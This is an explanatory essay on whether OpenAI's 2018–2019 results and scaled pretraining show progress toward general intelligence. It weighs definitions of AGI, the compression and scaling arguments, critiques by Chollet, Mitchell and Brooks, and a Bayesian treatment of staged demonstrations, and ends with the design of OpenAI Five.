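# Do scaled-up pretraining and public demonstrations show progress toward general intelligence?

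## The claim that scaling leads to general intelligence

OpenAI, a San Francisco company that began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory, produced three widely reported results in 2018 and 2019. Its program OpenAI Five learned the team video game Dota 2 and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. Its robot hand learned to turn a block in its fingers and, a year later, to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. Between the two robot hand results, OpenAI produced GPT-2, a language model (a program that generates text by predicting what comes next) that could continue a sentence or two of human writing with several paragraphs of plausible prose.

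The company's leaders presented these results as progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with something like the breadth of human ability. They reasoned that all three systems came from a similar method, that the method had worked better whenever it received more computing power, and that still more would improve its results further. The idea of AGI has since guided trillions of dollars of investment. Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived or become imminent with its new model Astra.

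### OpenAI's statements in 2018 and 2019

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its research director at the time, made the case in a conference keynote in November 2018. According to Synced's *OpenAI Founder* (2018), a news report of the talk, he said OpenAI had reviewed six years of progress and concluded that "near term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility". His evidence was a series of advances in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. On ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into categories, the error rate had fallen from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.1 percent in 2016. English-to-French translation had improved from 37 to 45 between 2014 and 2018 on BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. Other programs generated convincing images or beat professionals at Go and Dota 2. Over roughly the same six years, the computing power used to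 train neural networks had grown more than 300,000-fold.

Sutskever did not guarantee that AGI would follow. Synced contrasted his view with that of Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, who thought deep learning was unlikely to produce AGI on its own and called it "one tool among many".

In March 2019 the laboratory created OpenAI LP, a company whose investors could earn a limited return. OpenAI (2019) said it did so because the work ahead would need billions of dollars. Its staff had found that "the most dramatic AI systems use the most computational power", in addition to new algorithms. OpenAI also listed its results so far as breakthroughs in reinforcement learning, robotics and language, the fields of the Dota player, the robot hand and GPT-2 respectively.

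Four months later Microsoft invested $1 billion. Microsoft (2019) said the money was for a computing platform with which OpenAI would "deliver on the promise of artificial general intelligence". Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote OpenAI's announcement, which states the argument concisely. OpenAI (2019) listed one advance for each year since 2012, from vision and simple video games to robotic control in 2018 and writing text in 2019. It attributed them all to "the same approach", deep neural networks applied in new ways with increasing computing power. But it conceded that building an AI system still took "a lot of manual engineering for each well-defined task".

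OpenAI described much the same strategy to reporters. *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) covered the three results and reported that OpenAI suspected the way to AGI was to keep increasing the volume of data in its experiments, and with it the number of servers. One estimate put the computing bill for the Dota work alone in the millions of dollars. That October, Sam Altman, the chief executive, made a stronger claim on stage than the company had made in writing. "We figured out how to do it," he said of software that learns, giving the Dota system as his example and comparing the achievement to working out how to go to the moon. *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) reported the remark, along with critics' view that OpenAI exaggerated its technical abilities. OpenAI's staff voted every year on when AGI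 would arrive. *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) reported that their estimates differed widely, with half the laboratory betting on a date within 15 years.

The belief in scale seems to have grown out of the Dota project. On the podcast Cheeky Pint in 2025, Brockman recalled that OpenAI had not set out to prove anything about scale. He said the team began training on 16 processor cores, moved to 32, and kept doubling the computing power nearly every week, and performance doubled each time. He kept expecting the gains to taper off, and they "just never did". He was speaking years later, and the gains were in how well one program played one game.

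### How the systems learn

A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training consists of running the calculation, measuring the error in its output, and adjusting every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Computers repeat this millions of times. Scaling means using more computing power, data or parameters while keeping the method largely the same.

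Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, without giving it correct answers. The program acts, receives a numerical reward when it does well, and adjusts its parameters to make the actions that led up to the reward more likely. In self-play, the program learns a game by playing against a copy of itself. Both copies start out incompetent. When one happens to find a slightly better way to play, the other faces a stronger opponent, so the difficulty rises with the program's skill and no record of human games is needed. OpenAI's preferred algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), keeps learning stable by limiting how much a single update can change the program's behaviour.

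Language models begin differently, with pretraining. The model is given a passage from a very large collection of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). The training algorithm compares the prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model. Because the text already contains the correct answers, people don't need to label it. GPT-2 was trained only this way.

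Post-training is any training after pretraining that shapes the model for use. Developers may show the model examples of good responses, or use reinforcement learning to reward answers that people prefer or that a computer can verify. Brockman said on Cheeky Pint that GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, was in many ways "the world's best demo machine". Customers found many things it could do but struggled to make it do them reliably. Businesses could build on the models only once OpenAI had learned to do post-training well, in the GPT-4 generation. When a newer model does better on a task, the gain may therefore come from larger pretraining or from post-training that its developers aimed at that task.

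### Three claims in one

The proposition that scaling leads to general intelligence contains three separate claims:

- Scaling improves performance on the task that a system trains on.
- One method works in many domains.
- A single system becomes more generally capable, which is to say that it can do or learn a wider range of tasks, including tasks for which nobody prepared it.

Sutskever's figures measure performance on tasks the programs were trained to do. The ImageNet error rate fell because programs became better at sorting photographs, but they could not translate French. Brockman's story of the doubling cores is evidence of the same kind. This evidence is good, and there was plenty of it by 2019, but each item concerns narrow task success, meaning high performance on one task that does not carry over to others.

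OpenAI's list of yearly advances supports the claim about a common method. The most striking example is PPO, which trained both the Dota player and the robot hand. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, explained how this was possible in 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, an interview from the day in February 2019 when OpenAI announced GPT-2. He argued that the two problems are remarkably similar computationally. A hand has 20 or 30 joints to move, and a Dota player has 10 to 20 main actions. The hand senses friction but not the whole shape of the object, and the player sees only part of the map and must explore the rest. Clark found this similarity exciting because many problems that look distinct might reduce to a form that general software can solve. But if the game and the hand are nearly the same problem, success at both is somewhat weaker evidence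 of breadth than it appears.

Even if the method had worked on ten thousand very different problems, the result could still be ten thousand specialists. Every task could have a system that masters it without any one system mastering every task. Each specialist could also keep improving with scale. The claim about trained tasks and the claim about the method would then both be entirely true, even though no single system had become more general.

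A defender of OpenAI's position can answer that the learning procedure is general even though each program it produces is a specialist, because it can produce an expert on demand for any task. Altman's moon remark makes most sense on this reading. This is a serious answer, but in 2019 the procedure depended on engineers to build a simulator for each problem, choose what the program could observe, and decide what to reward. When an early version of the Dota program lost a tournament game to a professional who used an item it had never trained against, staff stayed up all night to add the item, as Brockman told Cheeky Pint. Much of the generality came from the people, and the sentence about manual engineering in the Microsoft announcement amounts to an admission of this.

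GPT-2 is a harder case, because predicting the next word may be an unusual task. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argued to Musser that it requires grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, so a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. He called language "AGI-complete". If he is right, the gap between the trained task and general capability is much narrower for language models, because getting better at prediction would make them better at many things at once. That would still not make the Dota player or the robot hand evidence of progress toward general intelligence. Nor does the argument follow from human psychology, since, as Musser pointed out, people who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, objected that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human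 being and would have read far less, whereas present models take in the entire internet. The case for scaling depends heavily on how much gaining one ability in a language model brings others with it, which experiments can measure.

### What counts as general intelligence

Bach and Agüera y Arcas disagree partly about facts and partly about what "intelligence" means. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that a survey two decades ago collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. Four definitions matter most for the argument about scaling.

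Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical one in 2007. An agent π acts in an environment μ and collects rewards, and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect there. Its intelligence is the weighted sum over all computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that can generate the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most, but an agent must succeed in a great many environments to score well. No program can calculate K exactly, so the formula is a theoretical measure that no one can run as a test.

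François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defined intelligence in 2019 as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains on new tasks for a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge. On this view, skill that a developer produces by giving a system unlimited practice does not count for much as evidence of intelligence.

OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the Microsoft announcement, however, the company described a system that masters more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert, and compared it to a combination of Curie, Turing and Bach. Machines could take over most paid work without coming close to that level. The charter's description does at least refer to something observable. Brockman recalled on Cheeky Pint that a board member told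 him in 2018 that near-term AGI did not feel on track, because if it were, AI should already have been delivering massive economic value. Brockman thought at the time that this was a fair criticism.

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a grid that classifies AI systems by performance and generality. Performance rises from "emerging" (about the level of an unskilled person) through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman", while generality is either narrow or general. The grid treats autonomy separately. It usefully distinguishes performance from generality, which everyday talk about AGI conflates. Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general.

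A program that plays Dota 2 better than any human and can do nothing else would not be a general intelligence under any of the four definitions. On DeepMind's grid, it has the highest level of performance and no generality. By OpenAI's charter, it has taken over one small profession, far short of the "most" that the charter requires. In Legg and Hutter's sum, it adds one very small term, because a program that generates all of Dota 2 is very long. By Chollet's standard, the finished player shows almost no intelligence, because it acquires no new skills and needed an enormous amount of practice to learn the one it has. The definitions differ on whether this program represents progress, and on how to judge a second program that plays another game equally well. Under the charter, the second program would be one more job, while Chollet would ask whether it had needed less practice or less help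 than the first.

Many people who say that AGI has arrived mean that machines outperform humans on difficult cognitive tasks. By this looser standard, the Dota-playing system counts as AGI if the person making the claim may choose the tasks.

Aguilera Briones examined this kind of slippage with a framework that grades definitions low, partial or high on five points: whether the definition yields a workable test, whether it requires breadth, whether it is explicit about autonomy, how precisely it sets the standard of comparison, and whether its meaning stays stable over time. The looser standard gets a partial grade for testability and low grades on the rest. OpenAI's charter definition gets a partial grade on all five. DeepMind's levels and Chollet's efficiency-based definition do well on breadth.

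Aguilera Briones tested the framework on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the looser standard supported the claim. The systems rated as "emerging" on DeepMind's levels and did not qualify under Chollet's approach. The economic definition could not settle the question without evidence that machines were replacing labour. Under a fifth approach, which uses tests from human psychology and requires an educated adult's whole range of abilities, the systems were strong in knowledge but severely lacking in long-term memory. AI systems have advanced a good deal since then, so the individual verdicts are dated. The grades are also one person's judgement, and Aguilera Briones assembled the claim from a common line of argument instead of taking it from a particular advocate. These limits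 do not affect the basic finding that people can agree on everything a system did and still reach opposite conclusions about whether it is AGI.

### Staged demonstrations

The choice of tasks matters for evidence as well as for definitions. Much of what the public saw of OpenAI's work in 2018 and 2019 consisted of staged demonstrations, public showings for which the makers of a system choose the task, the conditions and the timing. Calling them staged does not mean they were deceptive, since the program really does play the game and the robot hand really does turn the cube. But the makers choose the task after learning what their system does well, and the audience does not see the tasks they passed over. The makers may also gain from a favourable impression, as OpenAI did while it was raising money. Aguilera Briones recommends recording such interests openly, without treating them as proof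 that a result is false. Makers who choose the occasion still do not control the outcome. In August 2018, eight months before it beat the world champions, OpenAI Five lost two matches to professional teams in front of a tournament crowd.

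## What a success can show about generality

When a program wins a match or a robot hand turns a cube, it shows only that it can do that task under those conditions. Researchers who infer general progress from such successes also rely on a theory of what good prediction requires and on an interpretation of the field's history. Their critics answer that the same successes could have happened without any system becoming more general.

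### Prediction as compression

The theoretical case begins with an equivalence between predicting text and compressing it. Suppose that two computers hold the same language model and one sends the other a document. Before each token, both computers run the model and obtain the same probabilities for what comes next, so the sender needs to transmit only enough to correct the prediction. A standard technique, arithmetic coding, does this at a cost of about −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gave probability p. A token with an even chance costs one bit, and a one-in-a-thousand surprise costs about ten. For a text of n tokens x₁, x₂, … xₙ, the length of the whole message is therefore about

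L = −Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) bits.

Dividing L by n gives the average error in predicting the next token, which researchers call the loss or cross-entropy. A model with half the loss on a text compresses it to half the size. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out that the receiver also needs the model, so strictly the model's parameters should count towards the total. Their share becomes negligible if the model compresses enough text.

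Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on text, as a compressor of images and audio. It compressed pieces of photographs to 43.4 percent of their raw size and recorded speech to 16.4 percent. PNG, a format designed for images, reduced the same photographs to 58.5 percent, and the audio format FLAC reduced the speech to 30.3 percent. The figures leave out the size of Chinchilla itself, but they show that a model trained on text can pick up regularities in quite different data. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) reports that although language models make competitive compressors, predictors built from ordinary compressors perform poorly. It also proves that good language models correspond to good compression schemes of a special kind, which it calls monotone.

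Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, connected next-token prediction to intelligence in *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a model can predict the next token well only if it understands what in the world gave rise to that token. What people write depends on their thoughts, feelings and ideas, and on events in the world. A model that captured those causes could predict text better, and so describe it more briefly, than one that captured only which words tend to occur together. Sutskever also thought that such a model could surpass the people it learned from by working out what an imaginary person of greater ability would write.

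He gave a more formal version in a lecture, transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*. Take two files, X and Y, and a very good compressor, and write C for the compressed length. Compressing the files together should take no more space than compressing them separately:

C(X and Y together) ≤ C(X) + C(Y)

Any saving comes from structure the two files share. If X is a huge collection of text and Y is a task someone cares about, a good enough compressor will use whatever patterns in X help with Y. This is a mathematical reason to expect that pretraining on one thing can help with another. The guarantee holds fully only for an ideal compressor, which would find the shortest program that generates the data. The length of that program is K in Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, and no program can compute it. Sutskever linked this ideal to real systems by analogy,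 describing a neural network as a small computer and training as a search among the programs it can run. How close that search comes to the ideal is an empirical question.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) suggests that a model can predict accurately without learning what produces the data. The researchers trained a model on planetary orbits until it predicted trajectories well, then examined its inductive bias, meaning the assumptions that guide it when it learns something new from limited data. If the model had captured what produces the orbits, that bias should have favoured Newton's mechanics, but it did not, and the force law that the researchers recovered from the model's output was nonsensical. They also studied models trained on the board game Othello, which believers in scaling often cite because earlier researchers had reconstructed the position on the board from inside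 such a model. Here too the inductive bias was weak, and it leaned towards the set of legal next moves. A model can therefore contain much information about its world and still not rely on it when learning a new task.

Defenders of the compression argument can reply that these models saw only orbits or only Othello, and that a shortcut may work well enough on such uniform data that training never removes it. The argument concerns models that predict text on nearly everything. This reply is reasonable, but it implies that low prediction error is not sufficient by itself and that the argument also depends heavily on the variety of the data.

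Patel (2023) raises a different objection in *Will scaling work?*, a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic. The sceptic grants that intelligence involves the ability to compress but denies that the compressed result is intelligent. In his view, Einstein was clever because he could come up with relativity, and knowing relativity does not make anyone else cleverer than Plato. With a language model, the training algorithm does the compressing and the model is the result. This objection would be decisive if trained models could not learn, but GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could pick up simple new tasks from a few examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. The trained model therefore had at least some ability to learn, and the remaining disagreement is about how much.

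### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

In March 2019, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published the best-known statement of the historical case. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws on 70 years of AI research to argue that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton describes researchers repeatedly building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This always helps at first, but progress then levels off, and eventually a method based on search or learning overtakes theirs by using far more computation. He attributes this pattern to the falling cost of computing, which makes vastly more computation available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project.

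The first example in Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is chess. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Some 20 years later, programs that combined search with self-play succeeded at Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks displaced programs that looked for edges and cylinders.

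Sutton picked these cases in hindsight and did not count general methods that used more computation and still failed. Even so, the pattern is striking, and more examples have appeared since 2019. It supports the claim that one method works in many domains. But the chess program, the Go program and the speech recogniser were separate systems, each good at one thing, so the essay gives little reason to think any of them was becoming general.

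Sutton himself does not regard language models as a vindication, and calls them a dead end in Patel's *Richard Sutton*. Patel's summary of his reason is that they cannot learn on the job, and that continual learning will require a new design however large they become. Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the idea behind it is that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent must keep updating its approximations. In *Thoughts on Sutton*, Patel replied that imitating people and learning from experience are continuous, and that a pretrained model could be a useful starting point for the second. He borrowed Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels, which will run out but may still have been necessary to reach what comes next.

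*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer Gwern published after GPT-3 appeared, is the fullest defence of the claim that a single system becomes general through scale. Gwern defines the strong scaling hypothesis as the view that once researchers have found a design that scales, they need only train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. In the weak version, which he attributes to DeepMind, scale matters but researchers must still invent the parts of a mind one by one.

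He describes how a language model's error, measured in bits per character, falls during training. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits. Learning how often letters and spaces occur lowers it to about 5, and learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4. Learning which words go together lowers it below 3, and at about 2 the sentences begin to make sense. Between 1 and 2, the text sounds human for a few sentences at a time. People who attempt the same task reach roughly 0.7.

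The more impressive an ability is, the less it tends to improve a model's predictions. Always matching "he" and "she" to the right person, rather than guessing, improves them by less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of who is alive and who is dead, or following an essay's argument to its conclusion, improves them by much less. Gwern concludes that "the last bits are deepest", meaning that the remaining gap between a good model and a human reader consists largely of cases that require reasoning.

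A model might still reach low error by memorising. Gwern argues that memorising is the better solution only at first. A small table of worked additions takes less room in a network than a general procedure for adding. But no table can hold every sum that occurs, openly or implicitly, in a large part of the internet. As examples accumulate, the table grows and keeps failing on new cases, until real arithmetic is the more efficient solution. He thinks the same pressure explains how GPT-3 came to learn new tasks from examples.

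Gwern lists reasons for doubt. The necessary text might not exist, the models might need to be impossibly large, or a network might use its capacity to absorb more facts and never get to reasoning. He says the argument "never struck me as convincing" before GPT-3, whose results changed his mind. He says he does not know what a further reduction in error would bring, and knows of nobody who does. His theory explains why general abilities could emerge from prediction, but not which ones will or when. Two years later, he reported in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that "the curves have not bent".

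*larger language models may disappoint you*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, agrees that these models were a huge advance but attributes most of it to the smallest of them, such as the smallest GPT-2. On this view, making the models bigger mainly removed noise from abilities that the small ones already had, so the larger models are more reliable but not much broader.

Sutskever has also qualified his position. In November 2025, after leaving OpenAI to found his own company, he told Patel in a second interview that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He expected a further hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform what AI can do, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder,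 2025).

### First steps, performance and competence

Long before OpenAI existed, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected to treating each success as a stage on the way to general intelligence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived his objection in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which quotes his description of the "first-step fallacy", the belief that AI research has been moving along a continuum towards intelligence from the start, and that even a trivial improvement to a program is therefore a step forward. He thought the unexpected obstacle on that continuum was always common sense. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the fallacy to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell's examples of supposed first steps include the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3.

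The monkey analogy shows that it is possible to get higher on the wrong route, but not which route is wrong. A tree has a top, and a believer in scaling will ask what corresponds to it in machine learning. Gwern asks what specific task or number would convince a sceptic, and how the world would look different if present systems were on a path to success. Patel cites the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's finding that the human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect of a primate brain enlarged to that mass. If so, evolution got from tree-climbing primates to the species that landed on the moon partly by scaling up an existing brain design. That makes the scaling route plausible, although human evolution also involved language and culture, and nobody knows whether neural networks resemble primate brains in the relevant way. It is still a fallacy to cite a success as a step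 towards general intelligence without giving a reason to believe that the path leads there.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) argued that people judge machines as they judge other people, by inferring a wider competence from one performance, and that this inference fails for machines. When a stranger in a foreign city gives sensible directions, people assume that the stranger can also explain how to pay for the bus. The inference usually works for humans because their abilities tend to go together. A person who says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in the park can also say what shape a Frisbee is, whether one can eat it, and whether a three-month-old can play. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could produce the caption but answer none of those questions. A system can also lack competence within the task it performs well. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates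 Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) observed that chess programs that beat every human could not explain why one kind of move was better than another.

Today's general-purpose models can caption the photograph and then discuss Frisbees at length, so the narrowness Brooks described was a limit of particular systems, not of machines in general. His warning still holds, because abilities that go together in a person may not go together in a model, and a model's breadth therefore has to be measured. Econlib describes a January 2026 paper in which the economist Joshua Gans modelled this unevenness. In his model, greater scale raises average quality, but errors persist in places that users cannot foresee, and a system may do excellently on one request and fail on a very similar one. Users see an average score but need to know how well the system will handle their own request.

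### Skill that practice can buy

François Chollet developed the most systematic objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill at a task reveals little about a system's intelligence unless one also knows how the system acquired it. A developer can produce as much skill as desired by building in knowledge of the task, as the programmers of Deep Blue did, or by supplying unlimited practice, which is possible for any task that a computer can simulate.

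Chollet illustrates the second way with a very simple program, a table that stores situations together with a suitable action for each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and copies its action. It generalises only to situations close to those it has stored, and adding more entries never improves its method of comparison. Yet if the developer can generate enough examples to cover the possible situations densely, the table will "solve" any video game. Chollet thought that the deep learning systems of the time were conceptually similar and that their skill also came from dense coverage. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, which had trained on 45,000 years of play.

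Chollet explains the appeal of game-playing demonstrations through the history of chess. In 1973 the computer scientist Allen Newell noted that chess involves planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, and researchers hoped that a chess champion would need those abilities. Human champions do have them, since nobody is born knowing chess and a person must use general abilities to learn to play it well. A program can play well without general abilities, as Deep Blue did. Someone with general abilities can master chess, Chollet writes, but "there is no clear path from the specific to the general".

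Chollet distinguishes several degrees of generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possibility has none, because it never faces a situation it hasn't accounted for. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a known task, such as unfamiliar photographs of cats. Broad generalisation covers a wide category of tasks, including situations that the developers did not foresee. His example is a robot that can make coffee in a strange kitchen. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new kinds of task, and in 2019 only living things had it. He adds that the test should be "developer-aware", meaning that the situation must be new to both the system and its developers. Otherwise the developers may have solved the problem themselves and built the solution into the system.

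One objection to Chollet's argument concerns his definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a later commentary in dialogue form, expresses doubt that the intuitive notion of intelligence reduces entirely to skill-acquisition efficiency, though it accepts efficiency as one manifestation of it. For someone who cares about economic effects, it may not matter how a machine acquired a skill. A stronger objection accepts his definition but questions whether the amount of training data explains enough of a model's success. Dense sampling is possible in a game, where a simulator can keep generating experience. But no training set can cover everything that people might ask in writing, and Chollet himself says that dense sampling is impractical for valuable real-world problems such as driving. If a model succeeds there anyway, stored answers are a poor explanation. Pretraining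 also differs from training for a single skill, since one enormous body of experience may serve thousands of tasks. If it produces skills that the developer never specifically trained for, the result is more general than a single skill.

Chollet wrote that methods derived from deep learning might one day be capable of stronger generalisation, but that winning at Dota 2 with unlimited data could not show this. To show it, researchers would have to measure how much built-in knowledge and experience a system had used, and how different the new tasks were from the old ones.

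### Rival explanations and their tests

An impressive result has at least five possible explanations, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | What one would observe if it were true |
|---|---|
| Growing general capability | The same system also improves on tasks that its developers did not have in mind. It needs little extra practice, and its performance survives changes of wording, rules or setting. |
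| Task-specific engineering | Performance depends on parts that people built for this task. A new task brings failure until engineers have done comparable work again. |
| Very dense practice | Performance is high close to the training examples and falls with distance from them. Each new task needs a similar amount of practice. |
| Favourable choice of task or conditions | Results get worse when outsiders set the task, the rules or the opponents. A complete record contains failures that the public did not see. |
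| Contamination (test questions, or close copies, in the training data) | Scores fall on freshly written questions of equal difficulty. The system does best on questions that are older than its training data. |

A result can have several explanations at once. A system may have become somewhat more general and also had a lot of help, so evaluating the result means estimating how much each contributed.

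Testing a system on unfamiliar tasks is the best way to distinguish generality from engineering, practice and contamination, which all depend on someone or something having met the task before. Adding more tasks is not enough. Chollet points out that developers know the contents of the usual multi-task tests in advance and can prepare for each one, and he designed his ARC puzzles to avoid this. The names of tests can also mislead. Mitchell notes that programs surpassed human scores on tests of "reading comprehension" and "language understanding" partly by exploiting statistical cues in the questions. Patel's sceptic complains that MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam, mostly tests knowledge that a quick web search would find. It is also hard to establish what is unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the internet. New questions help, but they may still be reworded versions of old ones.

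Using one system for all the tasks rules out a collection of specialists. The system has to keep the same parameters, and preferably the same harness (the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and instructions). Otherwise its breadth may come from the engineers who adapt it to each task. Limiting practice, or at least recording it, addresses Chollet's objection. A system that needs the same number of years of play for each of ten games has probably acquired ten separate skills. If it learns the tenth from far fewer examples than the first, some of what it learned was general.

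The remaining safeguards concern the people who report results. Outsiders can set the conditions, so that makers cannot avoid known weaknesses. Makers can report every attempt, so that readers know how often the system failed. Sceptics and believers can both write down predictions beforehand. Patel observes that a giant library of memorised phrases could explain GPT-4's abilities, but that no sceptic had proposed this explanation and stated its consequences in advance. The same standard applies to believers. Gwern writes that he knows of no one who had predicted quantitatively where GPT-3's new abilities would appear.

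### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes it possible to compare the strength of such tests. In terms of odds it reads:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the result under general progress ÷ probability of the result under narrow success)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an observer gives a 20 percent probability to the view that a laboratory's systems are becoming generally capable, and 80 percent to the view that it is achieving only narrow successes. The odds of general progress are then 1 to 4, or 0.25. The laboratory stages a successful demonstration. The observer thinks this success had a probability of 0.8 under general progress and 0.6 under narrow success, because a good team with a large budget would probably have managed it either way. The success therefore multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.6, or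 about 1.33, which raises them to 0.33 and the probability of general progress to 25 percent. Three independent demonstrations of this kind would raise the probability from 20 to about 37 percent.

Now suppose that an outsider tests the system on unfamiliar tasks and publishes the result whether it passes or fails. This test is harder, so even a generally capable system might fail it. The probability of a pass is 0.6 under general progress and 0.1 under narrow success. A pass therefore multiplies the odds of general progress by 6 and raises its probability from 20 to 60 percent, more than the three demonstrations do together. A failure would lower it from 20 to 10 percent.

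Selective publication can make a success much weaker evidence of general progress. Suppose the laboratory privately tries ten such tasks, each independent and with the same chances as before, and publishes one success. It is almost certain to get at least one success under general progress, but the probability is still about 65 percent under narrow success. An observer who knows this can raise the probability of general progress only from 20 to about 28 percent, even though the published result looks exactly like the outsider's.

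Much of the disagreement about demonstrations is about how likely a system is to succeed without general progress. Researchers in the 1970s who thought chess required the full range of rational thought were in effect setting this probability near zero, which would have made a champion chess program strong evidence of general progress. Deep Blue's success showed that their estimate was too low. For the demonstration above, an observer who set the probability at 0.2 instead of 0.6 would put the chance of general progress at 50 percent after a single success. The arithmetic does not settle which estimate is right.

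The figure of 37 percent also depended on the demonstrations being independent, meaning that under either general progress or narrow success, the outcome of one does not change the probability of the next. Results from one laboratory are seldom independent, because they share staff, computers and money, and the same managers decide which tasks to attempt and which results to announce. OpenAI's Dota player and robot hand even shared a training algorithm, PPO, and both learned in simulators. If that combination works for one problem that engineers can simulate, it will probably work for another, whether or not anything general has improved. After the first success, the observer might therefore put the probability of each further success at 0.95 under general progress and 0.9 under narrow success. Two more successes would then raise the probability of general progress from 25 to only 27 percent.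 GPT-2 learned from text by a different method, so it is somewhat more informative as a third result, but OpenAI still chose when and how to present it. A success by a rival laboratory with another method, on a task that neither laboratory had picked, would be much closer to independent evidence.

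## Exhibition matches in video games

OpenAI's Dota 2 project is unusually well documented for a public demonstration. OpenAI published a long technical account, a list of major matches that includes the defeats, and several controlled experiments. It also let anyone online try to beat the program. Readers can use this record to estimate how much of the success came from scale, how much came from the engineers, and how far the program's skill extended beyond what it had practised.

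### How OpenAI Five played and learned

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each defend a base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and collects gold to make it stronger. Small computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, march towards the enemy base, and a team wins by destroying the main building there. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and players see only the parts of the map near their team's units and buildings. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) estimate that a game involves about 20,000 decisions, compared with roughly 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. OpenAI Five had on average between 8,000 and 80,000 actions to choose from at each decision, depending on the hero.

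The program received about 16,000 numbers directly from the game 7.5 times a second instead of reading the screen. These gave the position, health and equipment of visible units, among other things. Berner and colleagues took care to include only facts that a human player could find out, but a person has to click on units and menus to collect them, while the program had them all at every moment. The team bypassed the screen because it wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because drawing the picture for every training game would have multiplied the computation needed. According to OpenAI (2018), an early version reacted to events in 80 milliseconds on average, faster than people can. The final version took 217 milliseconds, slightly less than the 250 typical of people.

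The neural network had 159 million parameters, most of them in a layer that retains information from earlier in the game. Five copies of the network played as a team, each controlling one hero. The copies could not send each other messages, but Irpan, an AI researcher who followed the project on his blog, pointed out that each one received detailed data on all its team-mates. He therefore found their teamwork less surprising than it first appeared.

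OpenAI Five learned by self-play. In 80 percent of training games it faced its current self, and in the rest it faced older versions, so that it would not forget how to beat strategies it no longer met. Winning was not the only thing that earned a reward. Team members who knew the game also chose rewards for gaining gold or damaging buildings, and penalties for dying. A setting called team spirit, written τ, controlled how far the heroes shared their rewards:

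rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Here ρᵢ is what hero i earned by itself, ρ̄ is the team's average, and rᵢ is the reward that the training algorithm used. At τ = 0 each hero receives only what it earned, and at τ = 1 all five share equally. The engineers started with a low τ, which made it easier to learn individual skills, and raised it to 1 during training. In a small experiment, a version rewarded only for winning or losing, without the human hints, still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, though it learned much more slowly.

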